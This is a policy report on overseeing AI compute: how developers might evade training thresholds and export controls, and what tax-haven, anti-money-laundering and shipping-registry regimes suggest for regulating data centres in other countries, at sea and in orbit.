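Evidence is more limited at this scale. The largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman's simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. Rahman is confident that split training can pass the existing thresholds, but much less sure of the exact cost above 10^26.

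Rahman doubts that a regulator could find such a run by watching the internet, because the traffic is small and encrypted. Limits on bandwidth would fail too, since fast connections are cheap and common. Rahman puts more faith in registers of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, ordinary detective work, and limits on how much compute and memory anyone can hold without registering it. A register is especially useful because splitting the work wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips in total and has more of them to hide.

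When the developer rents its chips, regulators can also catch it through its bills. If every provider had to report any customer with more than, say, 100 advanced chips, one office could add up the totals and notice a company with 700 in each of ten places. Providers can't easily do this among themselves. Egan and Heim wanted them to cooperate, but recommended that the government first explain how competitors could share such information without breaking competition law. If the developer rented through ten different companies, the office would also have to find out who owned them.

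Bank customers used to split large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000 so that banks would not report them, and in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. A regulator could likewise forbid developers to divide a training run to stay under a threshold. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the developer divided the run to avoid the threshold, not that the data centres were linked. Such a ban would help most against companies with something to lose in the United States.

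### Early effects

On 12 November, four days before BIS announced the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared tighter controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The report relied on three unnamed people.

By early December, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, which suggests that intermediaries can act on a rule within weeks. But the total comes from a single firm, and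 some of the business may return once BIS grants licences.

Some of the halted trade may also have been harmless. A halt to all shipments affects a Thai hospital as well as a company that rents computing power to a Chinese developer. Banks behaved similarly when penalties for money laundering rose. The number of active correspondent banks, which make payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Costs and mergers explain part of that decline, but many banks found it cheaper to drop a whole region than to check each customer. A regulator that relies on intermediaries who fear penalties should expect them to refuse more customers than it intended.

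AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run the models overseas. The threshold covers both training and inference, but a developer can spread inference over many small, unconnected data centres without losing efficiency.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without first asking for comments, relying on a 2018 export control law, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is already in force, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS, which must enforce the rule, has also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

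The chip industry complained about a similar lack of consultation over the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, said that rule was poorly calibrated, relied on inaccurate data and would damage American leadership in chips. The 132-page remote access rule reaches fewer countries but raises some of the same practical problems. Morrison Foerster says companies should raise concerns about the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also thinks companies could challenge BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 had given operators reason to think those rentals were lawful.

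BIS had a decent reason to act quickly, because a public draft would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and fill data centres. The Reuters report suggests they were ready to. But BIS could have temporarily frozen new deals and then consulted on the definition of linked data centres.

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If Beijing ordered its companies not to tell foreign providers who owned them, a Singapore data centre would have to break one country's rule or lose the customer.

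### Chips that no provider controls

One gap is in the United States. The rule applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers chips abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in a Texas data centre. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. American authorities could at least inspect the building, or order the power company to cut off its electricity.

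Congress may close this gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced, would extend export controls to remote access, so BIS would no longer need to base its rule on a shipment of chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the bill has passed the House of Representatives. As early as July 2023, lawmakers had proposed banning remote use of controlled chips by users in China and Macau. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to drop than a BIS rule.

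Developers that own their chips are harder to oversee than those that rent them. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check or refuse them. Egan and Heim suggest that companies like these could keep the same records on themselves, but a company that wanted to hide a training run is unlikely to report it. The chip seller is the only independent intermediary left. It can check the buyer only at the time of sale, and chips smuggled into China avoid even that check.

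Developers can buy chips from outside the American supply chain without going through an American seller or cloud company. By Rahman's figures, a Huawei Ascend 910C has about 61% of the 16-bit speed of an H100 and costs about $26,000, against $25,000 for the H100, so the same computing power costs about 1.7 times as much. A developer facing expensive safety rules might well pay that if it could get enough of Huawei's scarce chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, which may deter a data centre in Malaysia that hopes to buy from Nvidia again but is unlikely to deter one in China.

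## What the campaign against bank secrecy shows about havens

A cloud provider abroad may check its customers only if its own government requires it to. A haven, meaning a jurisdiction that attracts business with lighter rules, secrecy or weak enforcement, may prefer not to impose that requirement. Tax authorities have long faced the same problem with banks. For decades a French saver could open an account in Geneva, leave the interest off a French tax return, and rely on Swiss law to stop the bank from disclosing the account. Since 2009 rich countries have tried several ways of making havens cooperate, and economists have measured many of the results.

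### Twelve treaties each

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 countries threatened economic sanctions against havens that refused to share bank information. To count as cooperative, a haven had to sign at least 12 treaties. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that all the havens agreed within five days and had signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between havens and did not help anyone collect tax.

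The treaties provided for information on request. French officials could ask Switzerland about a particular person if they already had good grounds for suspicion, but they couldn't ask for a list of French customers. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

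Johannesen and Zucman measured the treaties' effect using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data covered deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, for every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between a depositor's country and a haven, such as France and Switzerland, reduced that country's deposits in the haven by about 11% compared with pairs that had no treaty. Some of the deposits belonged to companies with nothing to hide, so the fall among tax evaders would have been larger, about 22% if they owned half of the money.

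The evaders mostly moved their money to other havens. Each treaty France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with France, so ten treaties would raise them by about 13%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60%. After France and Switzerland revised their treaty, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The press published secret recordings of the conversation, and the money went back to France.

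The fall in deposits is well established. A general decline in the havens' business is unlikely to explain it, because deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax, did not respond to the treaties. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker, because Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the shift once they controlled for everything that changed in each haven from year to year.

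### A 30% charge for refusing

FATCA, which makes foreign banks report their American customers' accounts every year, put pressure on the banks directly. If a bank refuses to report, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% for the American tax authority, the IRS. A bank that receives $100 million a year in such payments would lose $30 million by refusing, even if it had only a few dozen American customers. It could avoid the withholding by giving up American investments, but few large banks can afford to.

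Many banks couldn't comply without breaking secrecy laws at home, so the United States negotiated agreements with their governments. Most of those governments now collect the banks' reports and pass them on. By 2018 the United States had agreements with 113 countries. A preliminary draft by Belnap, Thornock and Williams (2018), *The Long Arm of the U.S. Tax Law*, found that havens were more likely to sign than other countries and signed sooner. This makes sense, because a country that depends on international banking has the most to lose if its banks face the charge.

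*The Offshore World According to FATCA* uses the reports to estimate that American taxpayers hold around $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in havens. Owning such an account is legal, so the figure doesn't measure evasion. The best evidence on evasion concerns the wider American campaign, which began with legal action against Swiss banks in 2008. Using tax records, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues found in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* that the campaign led about 60,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $120 billion. Most of them began reporting their accounts without ever admitting that they had broken the law. Other Americans put money into homes and art, which FATCA doesn't cover.

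### Automatic exchange for everyone else

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and investment income to the local tax authority. That authority sends the data to the customers' home countries every year, whether or not anyone suspects them of evading tax. The earliest participants started collecting data in January 2016 and exchanged it in September 2017. By 2025 the standard covered 125 tax administrations, including those of the main havens, but the United States has never joined.

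Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017. When a haven passed its law on the standard, deposits there fell by 11.9%, or $46 billion across the havens they studied (the published version of 2020 puts the fall at 11.5%). After the standard took effect, deposits in the United States were 10.9% higher than those in other countries that weren't havens, a gain of $60 billion. This gain was larger than the havens' loss, so at least part of it probably came from elsewhere. But it suggests that savers who wanted secrecy chose the United States because it was the large financial centre that hadn't joined the standard.

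Two other studies cover longer periods. In *Hidden Treasures*, Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) estimated the effects of all the main types of agreement together, because a country that signs one is more likely to sign another. They also controlled for changes that affected havens and other countries alike. In *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?*, Menkhoff and Miethe (2017) followed the same pairs of countries for 15 years to see whether the effects lasted.

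| Study | Data | Information on request | Automatic exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | 13 havens, 2003–2011 | Deposits fell 11% | Ends before the standard |
| Casi and colleagues | Havens and other countries, 2014–2017 | Not estimated | Fell 11.9% |
| Beer and colleagues | 39 countries holding deposits, 1995–2018 | Fell 8–12%, but weak evidence | Fell about 25% |
| Menkhoff and Miethe | 1,397 pairs of countries, 2003–2017 | Fell 27.5%, then faded | Similar at first |

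The studies disagree most about whether automatic exchange is a real improvement. Beer and colleagues think it is. Menkhoff and Miethe are doubtful, because the older treaties also had a strong effect at first, but it wore off, and those signed after 2010 had none. They think evaders found new ways to hide and will do so again. Menkhoff and Miethe's data end only a few months after the first automatic exchange, so they couldn't observe whether its effect faded too.

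All four studies count deposits, which are an imperfect measure of evasion. If a saver starts declaring a Swiss account and leaves the money there, evasion falls but the deposit figures don't change. Danish researchers avoided this problem by using their tax administration's data. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, Parrinello's (2026) review for the EU Tax Observatory, they estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax lost on wealth hidden abroad. Wealth held offshore had not fallen, but much less of it was hidden.

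An AI regulator could define success in the same way. If a developer trains a model in Malaysia and the regulator learns about it in time to require the right tests, it doesn't matter much that the computation moved.

### Where the standard leaks

Denmark may not be typical. Havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold, and Parrinello traces the gap to several weaknesses.

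Companies hold large sums. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. The Danish and British authorities could match only 60% of passive companies, those without a real business, to their true owners. For accounts in people's own names, match rates ranged from 82% to 96% in the countries that shared figures. Companies with a real business don't have to name their owners, and the customer first declares which kind of company it is.

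The duty to report can also end up with the wrong firm. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man showed that the bank didn't have to report 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the customers controlled. Compute oversight has a similar problem when a developer owns its data centre and has to report on itself.

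Savers also moved money into assets the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property. Other savers bought a second passport, sometimes for as little as $100,000, so that banks would send their data to the wrong country. After countries began selling citizenship, deposits from those countries in havens rose by about 50%.

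The largest differences came from enforcement, so a country that signs an agreement but employs nobody to check its banks is in effect still a haven. Parrinello cites research in which strong enforcement by a haven increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect.

### A minimum tax with an American exemption

Companies use havens too, but usually to pay less tax openly. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The missing $10 million is collected in this order:

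1. The haven can charge a domestic top-up tax and keep the money.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the parent company can charge the group.
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

The haven no longer attracts the group by declining to collect the $10 million, because another country will collect it. This is a clever way to deal with displacement because the rule works even if some havens never sign. Several havens decided to collect the tax themselves. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025.

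The United States helped negotiate the deal but never adopted it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. Congress dropped the provision after the G7 promised an exemption, and in January 2026 more than 140 countries approved the exemption. Groups with an American parent are now exempt from the second and third steps but still owe the first. The United States also has its own, generally milder, minimum tax on their foreign profits. Formally, any country with a suitable tax system can apply for the same treatment.

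It is too early to measure the result. The OECD predicted in 2024 that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, but it made that estimate before the exemption. Havens now have less reason to keep their own top-up taxes on American groups, because no other country collects the full difference if they stop.

### Grey lists and black lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standards against money laundering, cannot fine a country. It sends assessors to examine the country's laws and judge against 11 outcomes whether they work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses usually get about a year to improve. After that, FATF can put them on its grey list, which means they have agreed to a plan and FATF is monitoring it. The black list is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF asks its members to take measures against some of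 the countries on it.

Banks punish countries that FATF grey-lists, even though FATF doesn't ask anyone to, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and a greater risk of fines. The political scientist Julia Morse called this market enforcement in a 2019 article. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made financing terrorism a crime, and found that listing significantly increased the number that did so. International banks had moved resources away from listed countries, which made it costly not to comply.

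Estimates of that cost vary widely. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to pick out the other factors that affect capital flows, and found that grey-listing cut inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is a very large effect, and no statistical method can entirely separate it from the other troubles that listed countries often have. A 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, which used records of international bank payments, found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before.

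Being put on the grey list may have little economic effect on rich hubs. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, and foreign direct investment there reached a record in 2022 and rose again the next year. Its government still passed reforms to get off the list, so the embarrassment seems to have mattered.

### Partial coverage moves the activity

The first lesson for AI is that when a rule covers only some havens, business moves to the rest. The evidence is good but easy to overstate. Most deposits stayed put after the 2009 treaties, and Menkhoff and Miethe found that movement between havens could not by itself explain what they observed. Evaders may also have stayed because the risk of detection was still small, so a treaty that raised that risk further might have moved more money.

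The closest counterpart in AI is the American list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. A local cloud company that can't get a licence has a reason to expand in a country that isn't on the list. Most of the response in the deposit data came at least two quarters after a treaty. Building new data centres would take longer, so little movement by early 2027 would not show that the list had avoided the problem.

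But deposits are far easier to move to a haven than large-scale computing. A bank can accept another billion dollars by changing a number in its records. Suppose a haven has 50,000 advanced chips, and only 5,000 are unused. A developer that needs 30,000 must outbid existing customers or wait for the haven to get more chips, which it can't easily do if sellers refuse to supply it.

Covering every host is also more realistic for compute than it was for banking. Johannesen and Zucman counted 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories that might want their information, so covering every pair would have taken around 11,000 bilateral treaties. They thought a single agreement that brought in all the havens at once would have worked better than signing them up one at a time, and the Common Reporting Standard came close to that. For compute, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found large cloud companies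 offering AI chips in only 30 countries. The number has surely grown since, but one agreement among a few dozen hosts could cover most of the world's large data centres.

### What gets a haven to join

Havens signed treaties when refusing threatened their access to a market they needed, but it is less clear how much the treaties achieved. Many were with other havens, and some havens later did little to check their banks. Such pressure gets havens to sign quickly, but a regulator still has to measure what they do afterward.

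FATCA also helped because its penalty recurred: a bank that didn't comply would lose 30% of its American dividends every year. BIS has threatened to restrict access to chips for countries that tolerate evasion, but this gives less leverage, because a haven that has enough chips can keep using them for years. The threat works best against countries that are still building, as most of the new hubs are. Control over access to users gives more lasting leverage, at least over a developer that sells its model and needs paying customers every month.

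### States that exempt themselves

The United States demanded information through FATCA, stayed out of the common standard and won an exemption from the minimum tax. Beer and colleagues found that deposits from havens into the United States rose after it signed FATCA agreements. They suggest this may be partly because American banks have no equivalent duty to report foreign customers. FATF judged in 2016 that the United States failed its standard on identifying the owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list.

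Nearly all the evidence that powerful states exempt themselves from the rules comes from one country. China, Japan, Germany and the UK all exchange information under the common standard, and so does Switzerland, whose banks had a great deal to lose. FATF has also grey-listed two of its own members, Turkey and South Africa.

The American exemption did limited damage to the common standard, and Denmark closed most of its gap without American help. But the United States matters more than any other country for AI, because most new AI compute ends up there and American companies run many of the large data centres elsewhere. An international regime that exempted American developers would leave out most of what it was meant to cover. It might still be useful for catching the exceptional developer that fled to a small haven.

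### A debt can wait

Late discovery does less harm in tax enforcement than in AI oversight. If a saver hid $10 million in 2016 and the tax authority learns of it in 2020, the bank probably still has the records and the saver still owes the tax, with interest and penalties. The state has lost some time and perhaps some money. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them.

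The Common Reporting Standard's yearly timetable would be nearly useless for overseeing AI training. A run that began on 1 January 2016 and lasted four and a half months, about the longest that makes commercial sense by Rahman's calculation, would have ended in mid-May. Foreign authorities received data for that year in September 2017, about 16 months after the run would have ended. AI regulators would need notice before a large run starts, or at least reports during it.

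Governments overseeing AI have one advantage over the tax authorities because computation is a physical activity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, which electricity meters record, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as a climate simulation, and nobody has published an estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Ansari points out that for now there is no independent technical check on the compute figures developers report, so the thresholds in laws such as the EU AI Act depend on self-reporting. Tax evasion was much more common where taxpayers reported their own income than where a bank or employer reported it for them.

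### Certifying countries

Several proposals would apply FATF's method to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups FATF with the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, because all three monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends aviation and shipping as models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed plan.

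One proposal would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. In the proposal's example, it would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent to an unlicensed developer. National regulators would carry out inspections, so that a developer's secrets stayed in its own country. A small state that lacked the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead. This would avoid a fault in the Common Reporting Standard, which gives a country data only if it can supply data in return, and so shuts out many poor countries.

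Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade, by refusing products whose supply chains include their AI and possibly by refusing to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these refusals a condition of certification. Each country would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this plan a country that kept trading with the rule-breaker would lose its own certificate.

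The ban on imports would be very hard to apply as written. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox, and by 2026 AI was involved in much ordinary software. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban, on offering access to models trained in an uncertified country, would be more practical, and the EU already regulates models at that point. But neither version would affect a developer that kept its model to itself.

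A list of badly supervised countries, without trade penalties, would probably do less for AI than it has for finance. Banks avoid grey-listed countries because regulators fine banks that handle dirty money. A company that buys a cheap AI service from a badly supervised country does not currently risk a fine. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already sorts countries into tiers by the quality of their AI rules, partly based on whether they have taken part in joint investigations since 2024. Investors have no particular reason to care about a country's tier until some government attaches a penalty to it.

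FATF's slow pace would also be a problem. The Emirates had a year to improve and then spent two years on the list. In that time, a country could host eight consecutive training runs of four and a half months each before its status was settled. An AI body would need the power to suspend a certificate within weeks, and chip sellers would have to act on the suspension at once. The body would also have to judge countries on evidence rather than reputation, which the experiment with company-formation agents showed to be a poor guide.

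The great powers' conflicting aims are the largest obstacle, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which made inspections easier to set up. But the United States and China compete in AI, and each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start, perhaps outside the UN, with extra board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. Making enforcement a condition of membership is also risky, because if a large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or drop the condition, and few could stop buying American chips and models.

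A scheme limited to the countries that host rented data centres would be easier to start. The United States already decides, country by country, who needs a licence for advanced chips. A shared certificate could replace part of that judgement. Countries such as Malaysia or Brazil could qualify by meeting published standards, and a body other than the US government would assess them. The host countries are still building data centres and need chips, so they would have good reason to join. The United States would have to accept the assessor's judgement of which countries are safe to supply, and its record in the tax negotiations suggests it would want an exemption.

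## Data centres under foreign law, at sea and in orbit

A country can offer businesses a legal haven without hosting their operations. Companies from Greece, China and Japan own the world's largest merchant fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest ship registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). A ship can sail under Liberian law for years without visiting Liberia. A developer might try something similar by putting its chips in a foreign enclave, on a ship or on a satellite, where the law of a distant country applies.

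### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship needs a country of registration, called its flag state. On the high seas that state has almost exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, so an owner who picks a flag also picks most of the rules on safety, crew and tax. Traditional registers are for ships with national owners or crews. Open registers, which critics call flags of convenience, accept foreign owners with few conditions. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners moved them to Panama's register so that the ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Today owners usually choose open registers for lower taxes and cheaper crews.

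The ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. About 5,400 ships fly the Liberian flag, compared with 789 for the Greek flag. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the link, and open registers have flourished despite the requirement.

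### Inspecting ships whatever their flag

A ship has to enter a port to unload, and in port it is on another state's territory. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships there and check safety, pollution prevention and the crew's living conditions. They detain ships with serious faults until the owners fix them, and they can ban repeat offenders from the region's ports. A bulk carrier that earns $15,000 a day would lose $150,000 during a ten-day detention, plus the cost of repairs.

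European coastal states and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which dates from 1982. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 (60%), according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2026). In the Asia-Pacific region, members of a similar agreement carried out a record 35,546 inspections that year, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

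The inspections also put pressure on registers. The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, based on three years of inspections and detentions. Inspectors generally board high-risk ships every five or six months and low-risk ships only every two to three years, and a ship needs a white-listed flag to count as low-risk. A careful owner therefore loses time and money under a bad flag, and can respond by leaving the register.

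Panama, with about 15% of the market, was on the grey list in 2025. Its officials found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of detentions, and they imposed age limits, according to Lloyd's List. They also tightened registration checks and began targeting risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. Panama has since returned to the white list, losing about 5% of its tonnage in the process, The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports. A group of port states thus got one of the world's largest open registers to tighten its rules.

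It is harder to establish how much safer the ships became. The Tokyo MOU argues that its inspections help eliminate substandard shipping, because casualties and detentions have fallen together (World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the claim). But better ship design could have reduced both. A 2008 study by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff offers more direct evidence. It used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of deficiencies fell by more than half between one inspection and the next. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship that happens to be in a bad state on one visit will often look better on the next.

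Detention rates are a poor guide too. The Paris rate has stayed around 4% since 2022, while the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives an American rate of 0.85%. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rates depend on which ships they inspect. Some bad ships also avoid strict ports, including many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil. The five largest open registers now score well, though. Each has at most one negative mark on the 19 criteria used by the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

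The closest equivalent to a port for AI is the market where a developer sells its model. A regulator there could test models more often when their developers come from countries with poor records. However, port inspectors apply detailed international conventions that most flag states have joined, and they hold ships from other states to the same standard. Advanced AI has no such shared safety standard, so each market would have to write its own. Market inspections would also miss models that companies use only internally.

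### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains. Estonia made the first such arrangement with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia wanted copies of its essential government records outside its borders in case of a cyberattack or invasion. Luxembourg agreed not to enter the Estonian server rooms without permission, much as with an embassy building.

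An ordinary embassy remains the host country's territory and subject to its laws, but the host's police can't go in to enforce them. A data embassy is similar in practice, because the host gives up the inspections and seizures it needs to enforce rules based on a data centre's location. This did little harm in Luxembourg, where the only customer was a friendly government storing its own registers.

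In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let private data centres host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft has three types of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A company would run an extended hub under an agreement with a foreign government. In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider would serve customers whose data came under the law of a designated foreign state.

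The consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). Saudi regulators have meanwhile worked on other AI rules. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a Responsible AI Policy, a national risk framework and several drafts, all from the months after March.

The virtual hub matters most for oversight. A small haven can offer light rules but usually has few chips and little electricity. If Saudi Arabia let a developer use a haven's law inside a large Saudi data centre, the haven would no longer need its own computing capacity. The same Saudi law could also help a strict regulator. If an American company ran a hub in Riyadh under American law, American officials might get information there that they would otherwise have to request from the Saudi government. The effect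 would depend largely on which foreign states the Saudi authorities approved.

A data embassy would not exempt anyone from export controls, because BIS looks at where the chips are and where the customer has its headquarters. Analysts nonetheless thought the Saudi law would help the kingdom obtain restricted chips, Computer Weekly reported in May 2025. The law was evidently not essential, because it was still a draft that same week when Nvidia announced a deal to send 18,000 of these chips to a Saudi state-owned buyer.

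### Data centres at sea

The best-known attempt to put computers beyond the law by placing them at sea was HavenCo. In 2000 it began offering hosting on Sealand, a wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast whose occupants claim it is an independent state. HavenCo attracted a few customers, mostly online casinos, and went offline in 2008. While it operated, it depended on companies ashore for its internet connection, and its customers still needed banks.

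In October 2023, when President Biden ordered new reporting on AI, an art project called Del Complex announced a fictional barge with more than 10,000 H100s in international waters. Real floating projects have more ordinary aims. Two Samsung companies agreed in October 2025 to work with OpenAI on floating data centres, which Samsung said could save land and cut cooling costs.

A data centre at sea near the shore avoids very little regulation. A coastal state has sovereignty over the sea out to 12 nautical miles and jurisdiction over economic installations out to 200. A moored data centre would therefore have to be more than 370 kilometres from land to be subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction. It would need its own power supply and a satellite link or a very long cable, whereas a rented hall in a lightly regulated country would come with power and a network connection.

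### Whose law applies in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, so no country can regulate a satellite just because it passes overhead. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it, a rule similar to the one for ships.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for what their private companies do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. It has no close equivalent at sea. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek that the United States therefore remains responsible for SpaceX's activities (*FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). Article VI doesn't define adequate supervision, and its drafters were hardly thinking of AI training, but a government that wanted to inspect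 a company's orbital computing could cite it as a reason.

### Filings and hardware

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio and satellite regulator, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites in a project called Starmind. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites at least 70 metres long, at altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 kilometres. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033 and deploy half by November 2038. Newsweek also reports a target of 10% by 2035, which would be 100,000 satellites, about nine times as many as SpaceX now has in orbit for all purposes.

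Orbital data centres may not be built even if they are authorised. SpaceX itself has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters story summarised in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Google and Blue Origin also have plans for orbital data centres, and Chinese state media have described an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

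Data centres in orbit have very little computing capacity so far. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite the size of a small fridge in November 2025 with one advanced Nvidia chip on board, according to O'Callaghan's *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (2026). Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run an Alibaba language model in orbit. Its developers put the constellation's combined capacity at about 5,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to only a few Nvidia H100 chips. Even if all the satellites in orbit together carried the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, far more than these projects suggest, they would have about 0.006% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates at 17.1 million H100 equivalents.

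This could change in the 2030s. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $37.6 billion over five years on the ground with a grid connection. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 a kilogram, and $35 billion at $100 a kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 a kilogram now. Forethought expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of compute before 2030, but thinks it could take much of the new capacity later in the 2030s if SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes cheap and reusable. Links between satellites are slower than those inside a data centre, so early systems at least would probably run models rather than train them.

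### Shopping for a registry

A satellite operator could try to choose where to register, but it would have less freedom than a shipowner. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If a company from a small haven buys a launch in Florida, the United States is a launching state because the rocket leaves from its territory. The haven may be one too, if the company's purchase counts as the haven arranging the launch, which lawyers dispute. The two governments would then have to agree on which of them registers the satellite.

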